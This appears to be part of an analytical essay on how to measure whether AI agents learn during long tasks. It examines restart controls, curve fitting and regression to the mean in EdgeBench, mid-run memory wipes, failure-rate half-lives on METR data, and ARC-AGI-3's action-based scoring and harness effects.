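The natural control for extra tries is to give a forgetful agent the same number of them. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks that run for at least 12 hours each, Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues at the technology company ByteDance did this on 17 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. One agent worked continuously for 12 hours and kept its files and feedback. The control used the same 12 hours for six independent restarts of two hours each, with everything discarded in between, and kept only the best result. If τ is the length of a restart, the comparison after *k* restarts is

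benefit of experience = S(kτ) − E[max(s₁, …, sₖ)]

where S is the best-so-far score of the continuous run, each s is the score of one restart, and E stands for the average over many repetitions. The continuous run finished 6.9 points ahead out of 100.

This controls for luck but doesn't separate learning from progress. If a program takes three hours to write, no two-hour restart will finish it, and the continuous run will win even if the agent learns nothing. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the test with longer restarts, or avoid it by using only tasks on which a restart's score levels off before the cut. If the lead disappears with four-hour restarts, it probably came from the shorter restarts running out of time.

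The comparison is also biased against finding learning. Six restarts give the agent six chances to pick a good approach, while an agent in a continuous run may stay with a poor one all day. It might learn a great deal about that approach and still do worse than the restarts, so a tie is weak evidence that no learning took place.

Restarts also look better on a benchmark than they would in practice, because the benchmark's hidden judge can pick the best of six runs. A user with six different reports and no answer key has no such judge. Picking the best run this way makes the control demanding, so a win by the continuous run is stronger evidence.

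The average maximum is harder to estimate than an ordinary mean. With only six restarts, the control's value at 12 hours is a single maximum, which one lucky restart can inflate. Running ten or twelve restarts gives a steadier estimate, because the experimenter can average the maximum over every possible group of six.

### Long practice against short practice

Restarts make less sense when the agent plays whole games one after another and the question is whether practice pays. Epoch AI compares two groups of agents. One group plays Earthborne Rangers ten times (in some experiments 18 times) and knows that only the last two playthroughs count. The other plays only twice, and Epoch AI tells it to score as high as possible straight away. The learning score is

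L = E[best of the last two of N playthroughs] − E[best of two playthroughs without earlier practice]

Because both groups get two scored tries, the advantage of extra tries mostly cancels out. Both groups also try hard on those tries, so wasted early games are no longer a problem.

In its review, Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, suggested the more direct test of switching off notes or compaction to see how much they contribute. Epoch AI considers this impractical because models have to compact their context several times within one playthrough, so it reduces the amount of practice instead. The short-practice agent still takes notes and can use lessons from its first game in its second. The score therefore measures how much the additional playthroughs improve performance, and an agent that learned everything there was to learn in its first game would get a learning score near zero.

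Taking the best of two games also rewards erratic play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups average 10 objectives per game, but the standard deviation of scores (their typical distance from the average) is 1 in the short-practice group and 3 in the long-practice group, perhaps because practised agents try bolder strategies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two averages 10.6 for the first group and 11.7 for the second. The learning score would be 1.1 objectives even though the average game did not improve. Epoch AI has reported learning scores of 2 to 3 objectives for several frontier models, so an effect of this size would matter. Publishing the mean of the two scored games as well would reveal this effect.

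The harness settings have to be identical in both groups. Epoch AI found that changing when the harness compacts the context moved some models' scores by 1 to 3 objectives, about as much as the learning Epoch was trying to detect.

### Comparing models that start level

The comparisons so far concern one system at a time. To ask whether newer models learn faster than older ones, an experimenter also has to deal with the newer ones knowing more at the start. The team behind *EdgeBench* selected 18 of its tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 out of 100 on average, and then computed for each model

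learning speed = mean over the 18 tasks of (best score within two hours − first score)

By this measure, learning speed has doubled roughly every three months since September 2025.

Matching first scores removes the newer models' most obvious advantage, but two models with the same first score may still differ in how much they know. A model may first submit a rough draft to see how the judge responds, and that draft will score low however much the model knows. First scores of around 7 out of 100 also leave little room for differences in knowledge to show. A strong model may then spend two hours applying what it learned in training, and its score will rise just as it would if the model were learning during the task.

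Selecting tasks by their first scores can create apparent improvement by itself. If a model usually scores 20 on its first attempt at a task but by chance scores 7 in the run used for selection, the task enters the matched set and the model's later scores drift back towards 20 without any learning. This effect is called regression to the mean. Experimenters can avoid it by choosing the tasks using one set of runs and measuring the improvement in another.

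Extra attempts matter here too, because learning speed uses the best score within two hours. *EdgeBench* reports that newer GPT models submit more often but newer models in other families do not, and that later models turn a larger share of their submissions into new best scores. This is fair evidence that the trend doesn't come from more attempts alone. However, a more capable model would also have a higher success rate per submission, even if it learned no more during the task. The method doesn't include a copy of the model with its accumulated state wiped, so the doubling is best read as describing how fast models make progress from a similar start, with learning as one possible cause. Running each matched model with and without its accumulated state would help separate learning from other causes.

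### How many runs

All of these formulas use averages, and an agent's score varies from run to run even when nothing about the task changes. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true average. For *n* runs whose scores have standard deviation *s*, it extends on either side of the mean by

t · s / √n

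where *t* is a multiplier that is large for small samples. With three runs the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way, with five runs 1.2, and with ten runs 0.7. If scores typically vary by 10 points between runs, three runs determine the average to within 25 points, five to within 12 and ten to within 7. Going from three runs to five halves the uncertainty, which is probably the best value an experimenter can get for the money.

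Published benchmarks use few runs, mostly because long runs are expensive:

| Work | Runs for each system and task | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | 5 stateful (1 for the coding agent Codex), 1 stateless | 95% intervals overall, standard errors for each task |
| Li and colleagues | 3 per game | standard deviation between runs |
| *EdgeBench* | 3 per task in the main experiments | error bars over the three runs |
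| Epoch AI | 1 to 3 at launch, 10 from late July 2026, 5 since September | 90% intervals |

The entries in the last column can't be compared directly. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data, and a standard error from five runs has to be multiplied by about 2.8 to give the half-width of a 95% interval. Two systems that look clearly separated on one benchmark's chart might therefore overlap on another's.

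The stateless baseline needs repeated runs as much as the agent with memory does. Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once because the order of instances can't affect an agent with no memory, but a model's answers to the same question can still vary between runs. In their results for the individual tasks, each system's error bar for gain is identical to its error bar for reward, so the gain figures include no uncertainty from the baseline. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4 with its memory wiped scored between 8.1 and 10.0 out of 19, depending on the harness. Part of that range may be a real effect of the harnesses, but the gains for the same five systems ran only from −0.8 to 3.0, so even a modest error in the baseline could change the ranking. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so an experimenter with ten runs available for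 one system would do better to run the agent and the baseline five times each.

The order of instances matters for the stateful agent. If an instance that reveals a key fact comes first, every later instance benefits, and the gain is larger than if it had come last. Five runs in one fixed order give a precise estimate of the gain for that order only, so Asawa and colleagues shuffle the instances between runs. They shuffle only within each stage of a task, so that the environment still changes at the planned points, and they don't shuffle when the task's designer specified an exact order. Shuffling also spreads hard instances over early and late positions, which makes a late-minus-early comparison fairer.

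Pairing the scores by instance gives a narrower confidence interval here from the same runs. In the six-instance example, treating the stateful and stateless scores as two unrelated groups of six gives a 95% interval for the mean gain of about −0.04 to 0.29, which includes zero. The interval is this wide because the instances differ so much in difficulty. Computing it from the six per-instance gains (stateful minus stateless) removes most of that variation and narrows the interval to between 0.03 and 0.22.

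Even the narrower interval is too optimistic as a forecast of another run. The six gains come from one stateful run, and a single lucky insight on the second instance could have raised all the later ones. They measure how the benefit varied between problems in this run. To find out whether the agent learns reliably, the experimenter should calculate the mean gain for each complete run and base the interval on those means. Five runs of six instances then count as five observations rather than thirty.

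## Tracking an agent through one run of twelve hours or more

The scores at the start and end of a long run show little of what happened in between. An agent that goes from 20 points to 60 may have improved steadily throughout the run, or it may have had one good idea in the tenth hour. To tell which, an experimenter has to score the agent's work many times during the run without helping the agent, which could use the scores as feedback. *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance released in July 2026, provides a detailed procedure for this and about 38,000 hours of results.

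### Free tests, scored submissions and hidden snapshots

The 134 tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software engineering (36), combinatorial optimisation (19), professional documents (19), formal mathematics (13) and games (8). The designers estimate that a human expert needs 57.2 hours for the average task and 320 for the longest. In the main experiment, each of five models attempted every task three times, working for 12 hours each time.

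The agent works in a sealed workspace with the task's files and some testing tools, where it can run its own tests as often as it likes. To get an official score, it has to submit its work to a separate judge that holds the hidden tests or marking scheme. Depending on the task, the judge returns a score, a list of passed and failed tests, or a diagnosis. Caps on submissions and waiting periods limit how often the agent can submit. This resembles ordinary engineering, where people test their changes often and release them occasionally.

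At fixed intervals (every 30 minutes in one run that the team describes), the harness also copies the workspace and sends the copy to the judge for scoring. Agents submit at very different rates, so a chart built only from submissions would partly reflect how often they submit. An agent that worked for five hours without submitting would show a flat curve for those hours, however much its program had improved. The agent never sees the snapshot scores, because the extra feedback would affect the learning being measured.

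A snapshot taken in the middle of an edit may score badly or get no score. The published curves plot the best score so far, which hides both these temporary dips and real setbacks.

Results from twelve-hour runs also depend on how reliably the provider serves the model. GPT-5.4 had far more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. The team counts reliable service as part of what the benchmark should measure, because users face the same interruptions. That is reasonable for ranking products, but anyone studying learning should log the interruptions, since a curve may go flat in the seventh hour only because the server stopped responding.

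### A run with 224 submissions

In one run that the team followed closely, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the signal analysis from the paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves. The judge scored five components: the waveforms from the Hanford and Livingston detectors (15% each), a spectrogram for each detector (20% each), and the speed and separation of the two merging objects (30%). The agent submitted 224 times in 12 hours. Only 27 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more, and that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in a few jumps.

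The biggest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. General edits to the signal processing had stopped helping, and the component scores showed that the motion of the source was limiting the total. The agent spent 17 submissions calibrating the source's mass, and five of them helped. The score for the source's motion rose from 64.2 to 89.0, which added 7.4 points to the total. Over the next few hours, the agent corrected the Hanford waveform, raising its score from about 47 to 95 and adding about 7 more points to the total.

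The agent clearly used feedback to decide what to work on, which it could not have done without its earlier results. But what it learned may have been quite narrow. The Livingston waveform finished at 57.1 and the two spectrograms at 42.7 and 44.7. Both detectors recorded the same event, so a better understanding of the signal should have helped with both. The team says that much of the score came from calibration and parameter search, which did not replace a coherent analysis. The first valid submission had already scored 42.8, nearly two-thirds of the final result, and that part reflects what the model could do at the start.

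### From jagged runs to a smooth average

Other runs have other shapes. Some climb gradually, some stay flat for hours and some break through late. When the team averaged the best-so-far scores over all the tasks, the jumps vanished, and the average for each model closely followed a curve that the team calls log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average best-so-far score after *t* hours, Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and tmid is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling. The exponent β sets the steepness. Doubling the time doubles the ratio of points won to points remaining below the ceiling when β = 1, and quadruples it when β = 2.

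For example, with Smax = 55, tmid = 48 minutes and β = 1, the formula gives 39.3 points after two hours, 45.8 after four and 51.6 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3. These rounded values were chosen to match the published averages and are not the team's own fit, but the scores they give are within half a point of the averages at all six times the team reports. They imply that Opus reached half its ceiling in under an hour and that another 12 hours would add less than two points.

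The formula fitted the data very closely, with an average R² (the share of variation in the data that a curve accounts for) of 0.998 over the five models. It also fitted each of the six task families separately, and the fit improved as the team averaged over more tasks.

### The proposed mechanism

The team explains the curve with a model of how partial successes build on each other. Imagine a task as a network of small units of score. Each unit that the agent has unlocked helps it unlock neighbouring ones, as a program that runs makes it possible to debug the rest. If *x* is the unlocked share of the score, progress depends both on what the agent has to build on, *x*, and on what is left, 1 − *x*:

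dx/du = β · x · (1 − x)

The variable *u* is the logarithm of time, because each step up in difficulty is assumed to multiply the amount of searching by a constant factor. If that factor is two, an agent that searches at a steady pace needs twice as long for each further step. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid curve.

The derivation needs several strong assumptions. Any large set of unlocked units must help about equally with any large set of locked ones, which rules out bottlenecks. No single unit may account for much of the score. Across the benchmark, tasks must also reach their halfway points at similar times and progress at similar speeds. But software has many bottlenecks, since a program that doesn't compile may earn nothing, and the plotted runs begin their rapid improvement at quite different times. The team acknowledges most of these limits and offers the mechanism as one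 possible explanation for the curve.

Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The team compared the formula with three rivals from statistics, each with three parameters, and measured the typical error (root mean square) on the 100-point scale:

| Curve | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time (two parameters) | 0.717 |

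The best and worst S-curves differ by 0.014 points. The team concedes that it can't choose between the curves based on fit and calls its choice "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion".

### Why a close fit does not show learning

Almost any three-parameter curve that rises and levels off will fit an averaged best-so-far score well, so a high R² is weak evidence of what produced the data. If the figures are comparable, even the straight line would have an R² of about 0.99.

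More seriously, an agent with no memory can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose each task is a single problem and the agent has a constant chance λ per hour of solving it, whatever it has tried before. After *t* hours it has solved the problem with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Tasks differ in difficulty, so λ differs between them. If the values of λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/tmid, the average over all tasks is

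1 − 1/(1 + t/tmid) = 1/(1 + tmid/t)

which is the log-sigmoid with β = 1. Nothing here has learned anything. The curve rises because the agent solves easy problems early and hard ones late.

This also holds when β is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, studied how success falls with task length and proved that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less is an average of constant-rate curves. The log-logistic curve is one minus the log-sigmoid, so the result applies to the log-sigmoid too. Judging by the published averages between two and twelve hours, β is about 1 for Opus 4.8 and lower for the other four models.

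The team considers repeated sampling as a rival explanation, but only in the form of the Weibull curve, which describes memoryless attempts at one task or at tasks of equal difficulty. The Weibull curve fits slightly worse, but that doesn't count against memoryless attempts at tasks of unequal difficulty. The shape of the curve can't distinguish learning from repeated sampling, so the evidence for learning has to come from controls.

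### Experience against fresh starts

The main control, described in the previous section, compares one continuous run of Opus 4.8 with six two-hour restarts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the restarts averaged 36.1. This is the study's best evidence that something useful carried over, but it covers only one model and doesn't separate learning from progress.

A smaller experiment with 14 tasks used a method called the Ralph loop, in which the harness starts a new session on the same workspace at least every two hours. The agent loses its context each time but keeps its files, and the new session reads a progress file to which the harness adds the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. The differences on individual tasks were large and went in both directions, so these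 small leads mean little. But losing the context did no apparent harm, which suggests that most of what carried over was in the files. The files held the half-built solution as well as the notes, so this experiment can't separate progress from learning either.

The team also ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The team attributes this lead to better retention of experience. If that were the main reason, we would expect the gap to widen, because an agent has more to forget after twelve hours than after two. The gap may instead come from the start of the run, when a larger window lets the agent keep more of the task's material in context. Scores also have less room to differ as both versions approach their ceilings, so the narrowing isn't conclusive.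 To test retention, an experimenter could compare how the two versions handle a fact from the first hour that becomes relevant in the tenth.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

The learning-speed trend compares models by the points each gained in two hours on the 18 tasks with matched first scores. That gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, doubling about every 74 days. The team's trend line, fitted to the two leading models at each release date, gives a doubling time of about three months.

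An eightfold rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but calling it "learning speed" is generous. The comparison has no control without memory, and it sets its budget in clock time. A model that writes faster, or whose provider serves it faster, gets more done in two hours and would seem to learn faster even if it learned no more from each attempt. Counting tokens or actions as well as hours would show whether this happened. The GPT models also ran in a different harness from all the others, and both harnesses are commercial products that change between releases.

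The trend also can't continue for long on this scale. GPT-5.5 averaged 36.8 points after two hours over all 134 tasks. If it scored about the same on the 18 selected tasks, where first attempts averaged 6.9, it gained about 30 points, compared with about 4 for GPT-5-Codex. The largest possible gain is about 93 points, which leaves room for fewer than two more doublings, or about five months at the reported rate. After that, gains would have to grow more slowly even if the models kept getting better at learning.

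Finally, one laboratory wrote the tasks, chose the 18 and ran the models, all in well under a year. ByteDance has published 51 of the tasks and its evaluation software, so others could repeat the measurement on part of the benchmark. Until they do, the result is best treated as a sign that recent models make much faster progress in their first two hours, though the rate and cause are uncertain.

### How far ahead the curves reach

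If average progress follows a simple law, a short run might be enough to predict a long one. The team tested this by fitting the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicting the rest of the 12-hour run. The typical error was below one point for all five models.

The test was an easy one. Scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth and twelfth hours, so even a crude method will do well. For example, we can draw a straight line in log time through each model's average scores at four and six hours and extend it:

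| Model | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours, by the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 32.2 |

The line's typical error on the published averages at 8, 10 and 12 hours is also below one point for every model. But the two methods give very different forecasts for longer runs. After four weeks, the line would put Opus 4.8 at 76 points, while the log-sigmoid with the rounded values above would put it at 55. A forecast over six hours is too short to show which is more accurate.

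The team also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the log-sigmoid fitted every curve with an R² of at least 0.993. Across the 12-, 28- and 72-hour data combined, the straight line's error was nearly twice that of the S-curves. This is fair evidence that average progress on these tasks slows down and levels off within three days.

Four weeks is nine times as long as the longest run, and the ceiling, Smax, is the weakest part of any projection that far. The team warns that Smax describes what the agent could reach in the period of the fit, and that it may move if slower ways to make progress become available later. Human experts would finish most of these tasks in a week or two of full-time work. A project that lasts a month keeps generating new problems, and lessons from the first week may become useful only in the third. A curve that levels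 off on a fixed task is little evidence of how an agent would do on such a project. I would use the curve to plan runs of up to three days on similar tasks, but not to estimate what an agent could do in a month.

### Erasing the agent's experience halfway through

The restart experiment could not separate the effect of an agent's lessons from that of its half-finished work, because the continuous agent kept both. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Meituan, separates the two. It tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, each with a budget of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts from a program that works but performs poorly, and the score runs from 0 (no better than the start) to 1 (as good as an expert's solution).

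The researchers picked a point near the middle of a run and continued from there with two copies of the agent. One carried on as normal. They restarted the other, deleted its notes and stripped the comments from the code, but kept the code itself. Both copies therefore had the same partial solution, but only one remembered how it came about. The gain is the difference in score between the two copies' next commits (saved versions). The researchers compared only the next commits because a wiped agent can rediscover much of what it lost if it has time.

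Six of the seven models did better with experience. The gain ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, Meituan's own model. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, because a few of its experienced copies saved unfinished work that scored zero. Experience helped by letting the agent avoid dead ends and reuse settings it had already tuned. It sometimes did harm, when the agent kept relying on a mistaken conclusion or refining a solution that could not get much better.

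This is the most direct test of learning during a single long task among the studies here, and its design is easy to copy, but its results are less certain. Each average covers 32 tasks, so a single commit that scores zero instead of 0.7 moves it by 0.02, more than half of the gain for Opus. Experience helped Kimi on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, a split that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time. Stripping the comments may also have removed ordinary documentation, which would put the wiped copy at a disadvantage and inflate the gain. On the other hand, both copies kept the tuned settings in the code, so the measured gain leaves out any lesson the agent had already built into its solution.

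The study also measured how each model behaved within a run. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with similar average scores, 0.663 and 0.652, but improved by very different amounts along the way. GPT-5.5's first scored version reached 45% of its eventual best score, and the model then closed 47% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Gemini's first scored version reached 84% of its eventual best, and the model closed only 17% of the remaining distance afterwards. Gemini averaged 2.5 scored versions per run, which leaves very little learning to observe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final score was on average only 80% of its best earlier one. A best-so-far curve would not show that loss, which a real user would have noticed.

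Li, Yang and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then attempted other tasks of the same type with and without the file. Across 19 such tasks, the lessons raised DeepSeek's average score by 0.093, left Opus's unchanged and lowered Gemini's by 0.017. DeepSeek's lessons were to check constraints and undo changes that failed, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Opus spent six rounds on one task applying a caching trick from another, although the new inputs hardly ever repeated and caching only slowed the program.

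### What a constant failure rate would mean

Few experimenters can afford runs like these, so it is tempting to infer what happens during long tasks from data that already exist. METR has published the success rates of many models on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for how these rates fall, namely that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. If *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, then

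p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The length *h* is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

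The prediction for the 80% horizon is a little off. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, where a constant rate implies about 3 times. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he discussed a new fit of METR's data to a more flexible curve:

p(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

In this formula, λ sets the scale, and *k* determines whether the failure rate (the hazard, in statistics) is constant (k = 1), falling (k below 1) or rising (k above 1). Estimates of *k* were mostly about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. All were below 1, so Ord concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

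An agent's failure rate can fall over time without any learning if the data mix easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent never learns, so its failure rate is constant within each task, and it has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. On tasks of up to 30 minutes, its combined failure rate is about 0.63 per hour. Between four and eight hours, the combined rate is only about 0.09 per hour, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

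Zhao showed that this problem is general. Even if METR measured its curve of success by task length perfectly, the curve would still be compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant failure rate but varied the difficulty between tasks, and fitting the flexible curve gave a *k* of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task. If tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will tend to get the same result on a given task every time. Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate this spread in difficulty, then estimated how the failure rate changes within a task after accounting for it. For five leading models in an older release of METR's data, the results ruled out a constant or falling average rate, which is the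 opposite of Ord's revised conclusion. In a newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, and this can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao adds that a rising rate may simply mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

Another way around the problem is to vary the length of one kind of task, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did with generated tasks and 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion for each added unit of length, as Ord's first model predicts. In the other eight, accuracy held up until a critical length and then collapsed. So a constant failure rate seems a fair description when the tasks are alike, even if it fits METR's mixed collection poorly.

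Even if the failure rate were truly constant, the agent might still be learning. A constant rate would imply only that getting through the first hours did not, on balance, make failure in the next hour less likely. Learning could be offset by the task becoming harder, as usually happens when a program grows. Success rates also ignore speed, so an agent that learned to work twice as fast with the same number of mistakes would appear to have learned nothing. A falling failure rate would not prove learning either, because an agent that makes most of its fatal mistakes while interpreting the instructions would fail less often later on without having learned anything. To test for learning directly, an experimenter could use the Meituan design on tasks with a pass or fail result, wiping half of the agents at the midpoint and comparing how many in each half go on to fail.

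## Counting the actions an agent needs in an unfamiliar environment

A time budget favours models that run faster, so another approach is to count actions instead of hours. The experimenter puts the agent in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules, and records how many actions it takes to succeed. An agent that works out a rule after two actions has learned more from each action than one that needs two hundred.

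The main test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, released in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The only instruction is to win, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols to keep outside knowledge from helping.

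Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine mechanics from the earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ls20. On its second level, the player has to rotate a symbol to match a target and carry it to the goal, refuelling at stations that work only once. By the fifth level, the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to time contact with it before running out of energy. A player who learned on the second level what the marker does can spend the fifth working out the timing.

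### How the score works

An action is any input that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls are free. For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that finishes the level in 20 scores 1, and one that needs 40 scores 0.25. In official runs, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline, which here is 100 actions, so the lowest score for a finished level is 0.04. An unfinished level scores zero.

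The cap of 1.15 limits the effect of shortcuts. Without it, an agent that finished this level in two actions would score 100 on it, far outweighing its scores on the rest of the game. The paper's printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's current documentation limit a level to 1.15. An agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so a slightly better player and a far better one can get the same score.

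The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. Suppose that in a five-level game an agent takes twice the baseline on level 1, matches it on levels 2 and 3, beats it easily on level 4 and never finishes level 5:

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1.15 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.657

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 0.667. If the agent had also beaten the baseline easily on the first three levels, the cap would have reduced its weighted average from 0.767 to 0.667. The total score is the average over all games.

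### Whose actions set the standard

The baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public who attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once and without instructions. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best human player took. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation changed this. At least one level forced players to make an early choice without enough information, and those who guessed wrong could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions, so a baseline taken from one of the best players rewarded luck. The baseline now comes from the median player among those who finished the level, or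 the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, because under the old cap a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The change has no effect on levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-best player is still selected. In the foundation's table for the public games, this applies to the final level in five of the 25 games, and final levels carry the most weight.

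A more basic objection is that the baseline excludes players who got stuck. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. In the published records, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% represents the pace of a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is well above what an average person achieves. ARC Prize defends the median as typical of proficient players, which is fair as long as readers don't take a score of 50% to mean half as good as an ordinary person.

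### What squaring does

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to agent actions to separate near-human play more clearly from wasteful play. A plain ratio would give half credit to an agent that used twice as many actions as a person. Wasteful play had already appeared in a 2025 preview competition, where the two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination. The winner scored 12.58%.

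An obvious criticism is that the score penalizes exploration, which is how an agent learns. On a level with a baseline of 20, an agent that uses 20 extra actions to test an idea loses three-quarters of its credit for that level, even if the lesson speeds up every later one. The penalty is smaller on early levels because they have less weight. In a five-level game, those extra actions would lose the agent 5 points out of 100 on level 1 but 25 on level 5. This seems sensible when the early levels are meant for learning the rules.

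Squaring also can't explain the very low scores at launch, when every model was below 1%. An agent that finished every level just inside the action limit would score 4%, so a model averaging 0.5% must have left at least seven games in eight unfinished. The action limit may matter more than the squaring. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the limit's effect as negligible because a level finished very slowly earns hardly anything, but an agent that ARC Prize stops on level 3 also loses its chance at levels 4 and 5. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) relaxed the limits on actions and time in one setup, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 47.3 to 51.7.

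Because thinking does not count against the score, an agent can plan for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize calls its decision to measure efficiency only by actions "opinionated" and reports the cost of each run next to the score. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 in basic pay for each game they attempted.

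### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the two later models in its title. By the end of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for one model:

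| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little, but the difference between the columns is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

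The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI had criticised it in July because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to reinterpret the game each time from a record of its moves, without the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for Astra.

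Astra's weights are the same in both columns, so the extra points come from what the harness keeps between actions. The adapter contains no information about the games. Astra still has to work out the rules, but the adapter keeps its conclusions available. Retained private reasoning seems to be only part of the explanation, because Astra still gained 61 points at the lowest setting, where reasoning is switched off and there should be little of it to keep. Compaction of the longer history may account for more of the gain, although ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately.

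A harness can also contain lessons that its designers learned. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the designers' understanding of the games. The Provider Adapter avoids this problem because OpenAI offers the same settings to any developer for any task.

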